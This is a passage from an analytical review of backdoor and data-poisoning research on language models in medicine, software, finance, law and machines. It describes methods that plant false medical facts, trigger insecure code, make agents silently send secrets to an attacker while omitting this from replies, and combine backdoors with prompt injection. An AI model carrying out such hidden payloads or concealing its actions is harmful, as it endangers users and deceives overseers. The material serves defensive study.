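In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues planted false facts in a model without any training data. Like Das and colleagues, they used a rank-one edit, changing a single layer, about 1.1% of the model's weights. One edit made the model more likely to say that insulin treats low blood sugar, when it actually treats high blood sugar.

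They tested 1,025 such falsehoods on four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The false answer became more likely and the true one less likely, even when they rephrased the question. The falsehoods also appeared in related text. After an edit about nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, one model described it as a treatment for high blood sugar in several contexts. Perplexity on ordinary text didn't change.

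In another test, the researchers edited false statements related to US medical licensing exam questions into Llama-3, and the model changed its answers to 36% of the questions. Not all of these changes were necessarily from right to wrong.

Han and colleagues say that the planted facts persist over time, but they tested this only within single conversations, by asking about the false fact, changing the subject and asking again. The result is unsurprising, since talking to a model doesn't alter its weights. They also suggest that an edit would carry over to versions that others fine-tune, which is plausible, but this test doesn't address it.

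### Whether a false answer becomes a wrong decision

A model that states a false fact when asked may not use it when making a recommendation. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, measured this difference in October 2026 with a guessing game about capital cities. They trained eight models on false statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of France", and matching copies on true ones.

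In the game, a simple program has to find a country's capital among eight cities. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. The program still picks the right city if one answer is wrong, so a false belief changes the program's choice only if the model applies it fairly consistently.

The models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time when asked directly. In the game, the false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the truthfully trained copies. Overall accuracy fell further in most models, by up to 26 points, because mixed answers often led the program to a third city.

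Conversely, some models gave the correct capital when asked directly but still moved towards the false one in the game. In one experiment, the researchers replaced true statements with false ones and later retrained the model on the truth. It then preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but won only 10.8% of games, slightly less than chance. A copy that had never learned the falsehoods won 88.4% after the same retraining. When the false statements had been added to the true ones instead of replacing them, the retrained model still won 82.7%.

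The severe result comes from three runs of one model, and picking a city is very different from treating a patient. Still, it suggests that a hospital that finds a model's false belief about a drug and removes it through training should also test the model's prescriptions. It is also a reason for caution about the results from Alber, Han and Das, since all three studies measured models' statements about medicine rather than their recommendations for a particular patient. Yang and colleagues did measure recommendations, but they had trained on recommendations directly.

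### Who is harmed and who would notice

The table groups the medical studies by what sets off the wrong output. Jin and colleagues' experiment on breast tissue slides, where the backdoor became active only after fine-tuning, belongs with the first two.

| Study | Trigger | Patients affected | A test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Odd letters in a note | Those whose notes contain them | Notes containing the letters |
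| Khan and colleagues | Noise and a patch in an image | Those whose images someone has altered | Images containing the trigger |
| Das and colleagues | None | Anyone asking about the chosen symptoms | Questions about those symptoms |
| Yang and colleagues | None, apart from some dependence on wording | Anyone the model advises on the chosen task | A few patient notes for that task |
| Alber and colleagues | None | Anyone asking about the poisoned subjects | Hundreds of answers on those subjects |
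| Han and colleagues | None | Anyone asking about the altered fact | A question about that fact |

Researchers in both groups report that ordinary tests missed the attack. Better-chosen questions would help detect untriggered poisoning, though, because the benchmarks missed it by covering other topics. The GPT-4 version that advised against vaccines recommended them for 2.5% of patients instead of 99.5%, so a doctor who tried it on ten patient notes would almost certainly have noticed a problem.

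A weaker effect is harder to detect. Suppose a clean model gives harmful answers about vaccines 2% of the time and a poisoned one 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a tester would need someone qualified to read about 270 vaccine answers from each model. The tester would also have to suspect that vaccines were the target. Even a large effect can be mistaken for a model's normal behavior, since unmodified models in the Yang study recommended the vaccine to between 8% and 100% of the same patients.

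Untriggered poisoning can harm more people than a backdoor because it doesn't need a rare trigger. If 200 of 10,000 questions concern vaccines, and poisoning raises the rate of harmful answers to them by five percentage points, it produces ten extra harmful answers. A backdoor that works 90% of the time on a trigger found in one question in 10,000 produces about one. But a backdoor lets an attacker choose the victim, if the attacker can get the trigger into that person's record. An attacker who poisons a whole topic can't choose individual victims and would more likely want to promote a product or discredit a treatment.

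### What nobody has tested

None of these studies attacked a medical product in use. The true backdoors were in small models that classify notes or images. Yang and colleagues poisoned the most capable language models in the group, but the newest GPT model they used dates from May 2024, and current models are far stronger. Researchers have not yet combined their separate results into a backdoor that makes a large medical chatbot write a believable false diagnosis only when an everyday clinical phrase appears.

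Researchers have also done little to test whether backdoors in clinical text models survive fine-tuning on clean data. The obvious experiment is to plant a backdoor in a model that reads notes, fine-tune the model on clean notes from another hospital, and measure how well the backdoor still works. This requires notes from more than one hospital, but the death-prediction study and the Yang study both took their training notes from the same American hospital, recorded between 2001 and 2012.

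None of these studies measured harm to patients. In the Alber study, clinicians reviewed the answers for potential harm, but they weren't treating anyone. Yang and colleagues found answers that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. A pharmacist might well stop the ibuprofen, and a radiographer the scan. Researchers could safely test how often clinicians catch such errors by giving them invented patients and advice from a poisoned model, some of it with the convincing justifications that these models write.

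## Attacks tested on software, finance, law and physical machines

Outside medicine, much of the direct evidence on backdoor attacks comes from models that write code or run commands. An attack's success is fairly easy to measure in these models, because a program can scan the code for known flaws and a test machine can show whether a command ran.

### Code models that insert vulnerabilities

*TrojanPuzzle* (2023) studied an attacker who plants files in public code collections and waits for someone to fine-tune a code-suggestion model on them. The attacker wants the model to suggest an insecure version of a common function when a programmer later writes a certain kind of web application. A scanner could find the poisoned files if they contained the insecure line, so the attacker leaves out one word of it. Each file fills the gap with a random word, which also appears in a line that loads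 outside code. The model learns to copy the word from the loading line into the gap. In real programs, the loading line contains the missing word, so the model writes the complete insecure line even though it never appeared in the poisoned files.

The researchers fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on 80,000 files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. On average, one of the model's first ten suggestions contained the intended flaw for 20% of prompts, compared with 42% when the poisoned files contained the whole line. Before fine-tuning, the model did this for about 4% of prompts. Any programmer who writes this kind of code can trigger the flaw, so the attack is close to untriggered poisoning of a narrow subject.

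A newer attack uses the layout of the code as its trigger. Many teams use a formatter, software that applies fixed rules for spacing and line breaks to all their code. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, found that 68% of the popular Python projects they checked enforce such rules. In their attack, the attacker publishes a model that supposedly matches a team's formatting well, and the team's own formatter then supplies the trigger.

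They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model about 90 times the size of the earlier one, to tell five styles apart. They then made a separate backdoored version for each of five vulnerabilities, training each on roughly 14,000 to 33,000 examples, half of them poisoned. The table shows how often the models wrote vulnerable code when completing real scripts for tasks where the flaw could arise.

| Vulnerability | Original model, trigger style | Backdoored model, trigger style | Backdoored model, no trigger |
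|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to check input | 3.4% | 90.9% | 5.8% |
| Giving access to files outside a permitted folder | 3.5% | 64.8% | 5.4% |
| Running commands hidden in a user's input | 0.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% |
| Letting users put scripts into a web page | 0.3% | 95.2% | 9.5% |
| Letting users alter database queries | 4.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% |

The last attack was much weaker. Tran and colleagues suggest that Qwen's safety training weakened it, but that doesn't explain why the same model learned the other four so well. They used one scanner, CodeQL, both to choose the vulnerable training examples and to grade the results, so the models may have become especially good at writing code that CodeQL flags, and flagged code isn't always exploitable.

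The backdoors survived clean fine-tuning well. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training on 8,000 secure scripts left persistence between 0.83 and 1.0, depending on the vulnerability. Training on secure code in several popular styles lowered the success rate only slightly, and telling the model to write secure code made almost no difference.

The paper's case that the backdoor would stay hidden is less convincing. According to the paper's summary, performance on two programming benchmarks dropped by less than 5%, but its detailed results show drops of 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points on one and 6.1 to 9.8 on the other. A buyer who also tested the original Qwen model could notice the difference. A team that uses the formatter would also have the trigger in nearly all its code, so a routine security scan of the model's suggestions should soon find a suspicious number of flaws.

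An attack with a simpler payload can succeed with far less poisoned data. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports a success rate above 80% with 20 poisoned examples among 300,000. Code summarizers describe existing code in words, so the payload was a false description rather than a vulnerability.

### Agents that run commands

An agent with a backdoor can do damage directly, without a programmer accepting its code. In *BadAgent* (2024), an early demonstration, attacks on three agents succeeded more than 85% of the time after training on at most 500 backdoor examples. The trigger could come from the attacker or from something the agent encountered, such as a string of characters on a website.

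Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (*Sleeper Cell*, March 2026) used the year in the system prompt as the trigger. They wrote 1,000 routine software development requests and included each one twice in the training data for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the clean copy, the year was before 2026 and the agent ran the command the user needed. In the poisoned copy, the year was 2026 and the agent also ran a second command, which sent the attacker the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords. The agent's reply to the user was the same in both copies.

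After supervised fine-tuning, the model issued the extra command for 98.1% of triggered requests. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for attacking only in 2026 and for not mentioning the attack, which raised the rate to 99.6%. The results hardly support their claim that this second stage was necessary for hiding the attack, since it reduced the share of triggered replies that revealed the attack only from 0.23% to 0.16%. The researchers tested only about 100 synthetic requests, which they repeated with different amounts of randomness in the model's choice of words.

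The same team corrected the claim in September in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), which tested two Qwen models on 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 without. Fine-tuning alone gave success rates of 99.6% and 99.7%, and reinforcement learning changed these by at most 0.2 percentage points. When the models always chose their most likely token, no reply mentioned the extra command. The original 4-billion-parameter model, given the same command and its result, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The backdoored models had learned to omit it simply because the replies in their training data never mentioned the upload.

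They also trained 161 models with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. None reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up about half of the data. Above that number, success still depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same data and nearly the same training loss had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model usually also issued the extra command before 2026.

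BadAgent needed fewer than 750 examples, so that figure is not a general minimum. A different year in the system prompt may be a harder trigger to learn than a conspicuous string because the change is small. This backdoor would be easy to discover once the date arrived, because almost every request would produce an unexplained upload in the command log.

A runtime monitor caught every upload in the September experiments and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. But the malicious command was the same in every conversation, so the experiments don't show whether the monitor can recognise other payloads.

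Syros and colleagues tested agents under more realistic conditions, putting the trigger into five real open-source projects and giving the agents ordinary work in them. They counted an attack as successful only if the command ran and had its intended effect. One payload deleted the agent's working files, one sent every later command to the attacker, and one let the attacker connect to the machine. The models were versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

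The attacks worked 33% to 63% of the time in these projects with one poisoned recording for every four clean ones, and 84% to 95% of the time with one for every two. On tasks like those in the training data, they worked at least 86% of the time even at the lower ratio, so an attacker who tests only on such tasks could badly overestimate how reliable the backdoor is. The higher ratio probably took about 1,200 poisoned recordings, which is feasible for someone who publishes a model but a lot for an outsider to slip into another company's data.

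The poisoned examples taught the model to write in its reasoning that it had noticed the trigger and would carry out the payload. When Syros and colleagues removed these remarks from the training data, the attack's success rate in the unfamiliar projects fell from 95% to 1% in the smaller model and from 84% to zero in the larger one. Defenders might therefore catch the attack by monitoring the agent's reasoning as well as its final replies, though an even larger model may not need the remarks.

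A backdoor's success also depends on the software that runs the agent. In a separate comparison, the smaller model's backdoor worked 97% of the time in Claude Code, the program used to prepare the training data, but 74% in a program called Pi and 37% in Codex. Lazarus, the method that edits weights directly, was similarly less reliable with unfamiliar command formats. Syros and colleagues also restricted a backdoor to Claude Code by making it depend on a tool that only Claude Code offers. The trigger then did nothing in Pi, so a buyer who tested the model in another program would miss the backdoor even if they knew the trigger.

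Other attacks steal data that the agent has stored. In Zhang and Pei's experiments, the backdoored agent looked up what it had saved about a user and sent this data to the attacker's server, disguised as an ordinary search. The server could then return results that influenced the rest of the conversation, giving the attacker more chances to collect data.

### DeepSeek and politically sensitive customers

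In those experiments, the researchers planted the backdoor themselves. The hardest case to classify involves DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released for general use. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when the system prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

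Without any such mention, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model in the same tests, so R1's baseline rate was not unusually high. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. It amounts to about one extra vulnerable answer in every 12.

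CrowdStrike tried each of 121 wordings five times on each of 50 programming tasks, for 250 answers per wording. At that sample size, a rise of 8.2 points is only a little more than two standard errors. Chance alone would produce about two rises that large in 120 comparisons, and the Tibetan example seems to be one of the largest CrowdStrike found, so by itself it is weak evidence.

The whole experiment is probably stronger. The published list of wordings fits a design in which each political phrase appeared in 12 settings, such as a bank or a hospital. That would give 3,000 answers per phrase, enough to detect a difference of two or three percentage points. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't publish the combined rates. It used an AI model to grade the code. The model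 correctly graded about 91% of 85 answers that a person had also scored, which is accurate enough unless the political words affected its grading too.

*DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an earlier entry in the OECD's incident database, mentions nearly twice as many flaws for certain groups. CrowdStrike's later report gives no increase that large, though the OECD figure may be a count of flaws rather than flawed answers.

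R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. Its reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the raw model without an outside filter, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suspects the insecure code is a side effect of political training, perhaps a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere.

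The flaws also look more like carelessness than sabotage. In one example, a payment program for a Tibetan financial institution had passwords written into its code and didn't run. A saboteur would want working code with a flaw he knows how to exploit. A rise from 19% to 27% would also be small for a deliberate attack, given that Tran and colleagues achieved a rise from 6% to 91%.

It therefore seems better to call this a conditional fault than a backdoor, unless there is evidence of intent. A programmer in Tibet gets the same insecure code either way, and should test the model on prompts that describe the real customer. The distinction matters more for deciding whom to blame and what else to check. A deliberate backdoor would be a reason to suspect other hidden triggers in the developer's models, while an accidental fault is a reason to test any model with strong political or social biases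 for similar faults. CrowdStrike also found the pattern, often in a more extreme form, in a smaller Llama-based model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. This suggests a conditional fault can spread unintentionally to another model through training data.

### Trading, credit and fraud

Finance has much less direct evidence than software, although papers often cite it as a reason for concern. *TradeTrap* (2025) says that research on attacks against financial models remains limited and has mostly treated the language model as a standalone adviser, not as part of a system that places trades. It is hard to find published tests of backdoors planted in language models that approve loans or detect fraud. Goldwasser and colleagues use the example of a bank to illustrate a mathematical proof.

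The nearest experiment, in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024), attacks small BERT-type models that sort financial messages from Twitter by topic. It adds a malicious component to the models, so the attack is in their structure as well as their weights. In one version, a trigger cut accuracy from 75% to 18%, and in another to 7%. The trigger caused wrong answers, but the attacker did not choose which ones. The reported accuracies are all multiples of one-sixtieth, so the test may have had only about 60 messages. The experiment shows that the attack can disrupt a text classifier, but it did not test a model that makes trades.

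*Trading Devil RL* (2024) proposes a backdoor attack through data poisoning. It notes that banks use reinforcement learning in simulations, which is a reasonable motive for the research but doesn't show that the attack would work on a bank's system.

Some attacks on trading agents have the same aim as a backdoor but don't alter the model. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), an attacker adds instructions to a social media post about Apple shares, telling the model to focus on risks and end with a cautious or negative recommendation. This method, called prompt injection, would appeal to many attackers more than a backdoor, since they need only publish a post that the agent will read.

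Trading agents can also do harm without an attacker. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviews 15 academic trading schemes and tests language-model decisions in a simulated market. In one simulation, 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. A backdoor that made many agents sell on the same day might have a similar effect, but the simulation covers only the effects of the selling, not whether anyone could plant the backdoor.

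### Legal documents and automated judges

Direct tests on legal models are even harder to find than tests on financial ones. The most relevant evidence comes from general experiments on models that read documents written by someone else, as a law firm's model does when it reviews a contract drafted by the other side.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, combined a backdoor with prompt injection. They poisoned 2% of 100,000 general training examples so that models would ignore the user and obey any instruction placed between two copies of the trigger in a document. They then trained the models further to ignore instructions in documents. The strongest version of this defense, which used DPO, cut the success rate of ordinary prompt injections on a phishing task to at most 0.4%, but the backdoor still worked about 98% of the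 time in all three models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that a backdoor can survive training against a very similar attack if that training doesn't include the trigger. It is weaker evidence that a backdoor would work in law, because the phishing payload only had to appear somewhere in the answer, while a false contract summary would have to fit the document well enough to fool a lawyer. But an opposing party could easily supply the trigger, since it writes some of the documents.

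Developers often use one language model to score another's answers, as CrowdStrike did with its 30,250 answers from each model. *BadJudge* (2025) examines backdoors in these scoring models. According to the survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), attackers with different levels of access to the training data could substantially raise the scores of the candidate model they favoured. Such a backdoor could let a bad model pass an evaluation, and could corrupt training if the scores serve as rewards. But a corrupted judge does not automatically corrupt the model trained on its scores, as Rando and Tramèr found with reward models.

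### Vehicles and robots

The stop-sign attack in *BadNets* fooled an image classifier, the part of a driving system that recognises objects. A language model would more likely decide how to respond to them. In a text-only test, an attack on the language model succeeds if it makes the model write "accelerate" when a description of the road contains the trigger. In a simulator, the decision also has to cause a dangerous movement. On a real vehicle, the camera has to pick up the trigger in bad light or from an awkward angle, and a separate braking system may override the model.

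A high success rate on text therefore doesn't guarantee a high success rate on a machine. In the attacks on coding agents, changing only the program that carried out the commands cut the success rate from 97% to 37%. A robot's control software might cause a similar drop, or the attacker might avoid it by training on the exact commands that a popular robot accepts.

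## How medicine compares with other high-stakes domains

Anyone can post code where model developers will collect it for training, so a coding model is probably easier to poison than a hospital's model. But a hospital is less likely to notice the damage, because sick patients can get worse even with the right treatment. The table compares five fields on six questions. Most of the answers for law and physical machines are inferences from how people work in those fields, because there are few direct tests.

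| Question | Medicine | Software | Finance | Law | Physical machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply data or weights? | Staff, patients, data sellers, model publishers | Anyone who posts code, model publishers | Staff, customers, vendors, model publishers | Staff, clients, opposing parties, model publishers | Manufacturers, suppliers, model publishers |
| Do triggers occur naturally? | Yes, such as stock phrases and units | Yes, such as code style and file paths | Probably, such as company names | Probably, such as standard clauses | Probably, such as signs and weather |
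| How soon does a wrong output show? | Hours to years, and it may look like the disease | At once for many commands, perhaps years for a hidden flaw | Days for a false payment, months or years for a bad loan | Often only when there is a dispute | Usually at once |
| Does a person check it first? | Usually | Often for code, less often for an agent's commands | Usually, so far | Usually | Rarely in time |
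| Do privacy rules hinder auditing? | Yes, mainly across hospitals | Hardly, for public code | Somewhat | Yes, through client confidentiality | Less, apart from recordings of people |
| What does the law require? | General cybersecurity for US devices now, EU duties on poisoning later | No EU high-risk duties for ordinary coding tools | Non-binding US guidance, EU duties for credit scoring from December 2027 | EU duties for courts' systems from December 2027, but not for most law firms' tools | Fewer EU duties for machinery since July 2026 |

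### Who can get at the data

Many people contribute to hospital records. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) list radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among those who could add poisoned examples during their ordinary work. They apply findings from 41 security studies to eight hypothetical attacks on health care, without running new experiments. The success rates they quote, from 60% to 95%, come mostly from general benchmarks rather than clinical data. They have medium confidence in five of the attacks and low confidence in the other three. A high rating would require direct support from health care experiments.

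In one of the low-rated attacks, the attacker poisons the training data by paying 200 to 500 people to visit a health system's clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Software that writes up consultations puts these stories into the records, and the health system later trains its models on them. If the visitors are healthy, their tests will come back normal, so doctors may honestly record that alarming symptoms meant nothing. Abtahi and colleagues put the cost at $20,000 to $200,000. But a plot with at least 200 participants would be hard to keep secret for a year, and publishing a backdoored model would take far fewer people.

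Outsiders also write some of the material in other fields, such as contracts drafted by an opposing party and applications and complaints from a bank's customers. In all five fields, an attacker can upload a backdoored model and wait for someone to download it, so differences in access to data matter less than they might seem to.

Natural triggers don't set medicine apart either, since contracts and code contain as much standard wording and formatting as clinical notes. But a trigger based on patient demographics may be easier to hide in medicine. Abtahi and colleagues point out that if a model misses disease mainly in one demographic group, doctors may mistake this for a familiar health disparity and not look for sabotage.

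### How soon a mistake comes to light

A programmer can run the same program repeatedly on chosen inputs. This may not reveal a security flaw, because insecure code can still work well, but a scanner or another programmer can examine the code later. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point to see which treatment was better.

In the invented example with 10,000 notes, half of them about urgent patients, the phrase "this pleasant" man or woman makes the triage model label an additional 87 urgent patients as routine. Suppose 10% of urgent patients get worse with prompt care and 20% get worse if they have to wait. Without the backdoor, about 540 patients would get worse, including some whom the model labelled routine by ordinary error. The backdoor adds about nine, but chance could easily move the total by 20 either way. Someone would have to think of the phrase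 and group the results by it to find that about 20 of the 100 urgent patients whose notes contain it got worse, instead of 11.

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a hospital would typically take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, though elsewhere in the paper they give 12 to 24 months. Both figures are expert judgement. A long delay seems plausible, but nobody has measured it.

Banks are better at comparing predictions with outcomes. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) treats such comparisons as a normal part of checking a model. But a bank learns only which of its borrowers default, not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so a backdoor that rejects good customers would leave less evidence in the accounts than one that approves bad ones. However, American lenders have to explain refusals in "adverse action notices", which Legal 500's *Hallucinated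 Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) mentions as a reason for banks to be able to trace a model's output to a rationale. The notice gives a rejected applicant something to challenge, whereas a patient may not know that a model has labelled their note routine.

In law, whether anyone catches a model's error often depends on who gains from it. The other side in a lawsuit has good reason to look for mistakes in a court filing. In a contract negotiation, the other side may benefit from a clause that the model failed to flag, and would then have no reason to mention it.

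### Who can stop the harm in time

A clinician can reject a model's advice, whereas a software agent's command takes effect as soon as it runs. This is probably medicine's main advantage over software agents, but how much it helps depends on what the backdoor makes the model do. If the model recommends a dangerous drug, a doctor and a pharmacist may both see the order before the patient takes anything. If it labels an urgent patient routine, the label itself delays when a doctor sees that patient.

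The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, suggests in a framework for its examiners that controls should depend on the consequences of a failure rather than the sophistication of the system (OCC, 2026). A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC also considers whether an action can be reversed. A bank can sometimes recall a payment and a software team can restore deleted files from a backup, but a hospital can't reverse the harm caused by missing a heart attack.

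Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says that reviewers need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject what a system proposes. Someone who approves hundreds of outputs an hour in a bank or hospital meets few of these conditions. ProSight's *The OCC's Two-Sided AI Warning for Banks* quotes the regulator as saying that banks generally limit generative AI to specific uses with a person accountable for the result.

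### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Medicine may lose its advantage if doctors review fewer of the models' decisions. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor writing the prescription. Nobody has suggested that this AI has a backdoor, but the pilot shows how a regulator can limit the harm from any kind of bad output.

The AI can choose from only eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot covers adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems. The company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, and it must also report how often the AI's decisions match the reviewing doctors'.

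Doctors check every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, they review the prescriptions afterwards, once a week. From then on, they check at least 10% once a month, according to HealthDay.

The short list of treatments would protect against even an unknown backdoor, because a triggered model could prescribe only a fairly mild treatment. It would be less effective if the model also decided whether a patient was pregnant or otherwise excluded, since the backdoor could change that decision. It would be safer to have ordinary software apply the exclusions outside the model.

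The staged review is better suited to catching common errors than rare triggers. A trigger that occurs in one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. If the backdoor later affected ten prescriptions and doctors checked a random 10%, they would have a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, as saying that the company tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such testing is a good check of ordinary accuracy, but it would reveal a backdoor only if some of the cases contained the trigger.

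The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, told the Los Angeles Times that AI shouldn't practise medicine on its own and doubted that it could meet the standards expected of doctors. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argued that acne creams carry little risk. Both could be right, because the case for this pilot depends on the drugs being mild and doesn't extend to stronger ones. The triage model can't be protected by a similar limit, because it has to be able to call patients routine.

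### Whether small datasets increase the danger

Abtahi and colleagues argue that the small, specialised datasets common in medical imaging make poisoning more dangerous. In their example, 250 poisoned images would make up 2.5% of a 10,000-image dataset. This argument is hard to reconcile with another of their main claims, that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share. They reason that training a model three to five times on 250 poisoned images exposes it to them 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean images there are. If that is right, a small dataset doesn't reduce the number of poisoned images an attacker needs. The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues support this for rare triggers.

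Abtahi and colleagues also say that a higher share of poison helps the attacker avoid statistical detection, but they don't explain why, and the opposite seems more likely. Someone who looked at 200 random images from the set of 10,000, which includes 250 poisoned images, would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one of the 250. If the same 250 were in a set of a million, the chance would be 5%. A reviewer who saw a wrongly labelled scan might still take it for an honest mistake, but could at least question it.

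A better reason to worry about small datasets is that they have fewer correctly labelled examples that can contradict an everyday trigger. In the earlier example of a hospital with 100,000 notes, the attacker's 250 made up only 11% of the notes containing "this pleasant". If the hospital had only 5,000 notes, they would make up 71%, and the model would probably learn the backdoor much more easily.

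Small datasets may also make preference data easier to poison, because Rando and Tramèr suspected that the share of poisoned comparisons matters more there than the number. If they are right, and the 5% they needed holds elsewhere, 50 poisoned comparisons might be enough to backdoor a model that a hospital adapts with 1,000. Untriggered poisoning also becomes easier when there is less clean data to counteract it. Small datasets therefore increase the danger in some cases, but not for the rare triggers behind the fixed-number result. This isn't specific to medicine, since a law firm may have even fewer contracts to train on.

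### Privacy rules and auditing

To find poisoned records, an investigator may have to compare the records of many patients, sometimes from different hospitals. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the EU's data protection law, GDPR, make this harder, though Abtahi and colleagues call them practical hurdles rather than absolute bars. HIPAA allows hospitals to use records for their own operations, and for research under conditions such as removing identities or getting an ethics board's approval. GDPR can also permit security work. But most hospitals avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

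Privacy is a bigger obstacle when several hospitals train a shared model through federated learning. Each hospital trains on its own records and shares only the changes to the weights. If one hospital sends a poisoned update, the others can't inspect the records behind it and may not be able to tell who sent it.

Patient privacy rules restrict the sharing of records much more than they restrict tests of the model itself. A hospital can scan downloaded weights for a backdoor without showing anyone a patient's note. Similarly, law firms can't freely pool documents for training with other firms, because they owe each client confidentiality.

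Abtahi and colleagues propose an audit that a hospital could run internally, in which several different models handle the same cases and staff investigate unusual patterns of disagreement. They note that even expert radiologists disagree on 3% to 5% of cases. If two triage models normally disagreed on 400 of 10,000 notes (4%), the 87 extra errors from the stock phrase would stand out, but the four from a much rarer trigger would not. If the hospital had trained both models on the same poisoned notes, they would agree on the wrong answer and the audit would miss it. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the proposal in a clinic.

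### What the law requires

Few rules mention data poisoning, and those that do are not yet in force or not binding.

| Rule | Does it name data poisoning? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products |
| US device law, section 524B | No, it covers cybersecurity in general | Binding since 29 March 2023 |
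| US draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Yes | Published in January 2025, still a draft |
| US guidance on banks' models | No | Issued on 17 April 2026, not binding |
| OCC framework for bank examiners | Yes | Issued on 4 November 2026, adds no duties |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to have suitable protection against tampering with training data and pretrained components, so it covers both poisoned examples and backdoored weights. An amending law postponed the Act's high-risk duties in July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* lists checks on people's creditworthiness among the high-risk uses, and Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* puts medical devices under the later of the two new dates. The earlier date covers emergency patient triage, so it could apply to the invented triage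 model.

A listed system already on the market in December 2027 comes under these duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified. Abtahi and colleagues complain that the Act has no specific requirement for adversarial testing of medical devices. Their complaint is consistent with Article 15, which names the threat but doesn't specify which protections to use. According to Orrick, the amending law also moved machinery to a part of the Act with fewer obligations.

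The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Censinet's *FDA guidance post market medical device cybersecurity* lists the current duties, which include monitoring for vulnerabilities, issuing security updates and listing each device's software components. The component list could help a hospital trace a faulty component, but it wouldn't show whether a model's weights contain a backdoor.

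The FDA's draft guidance addresses the problem more directly. It would ask manufacturers which clinics supplied the training data and how people labelled it, and it generally expects test data from other clinics. Testing a model on other clinics' notes could expose a backdoor triggered by an everyday phrase, if enough of those notes contain the phrase. The draft isn't binding, but Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a sharp rise in the agency's questions about issues like data poisoning, even for products that don't connect to the internet. Manufacturers may therefore have to answer such questions before the FDA issues any final guidance on AI devices.

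Bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models in April 2026, but left out generative AI and agents because the technology was changing too fast. The OCC's framework covers both. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says the framework lists data and model poisoning among the threats examiners should know about. The framework puts real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk levels. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) notes that a bank's coding assistants may also deserve stricter treatment if they can affect live systems or customer accounts.

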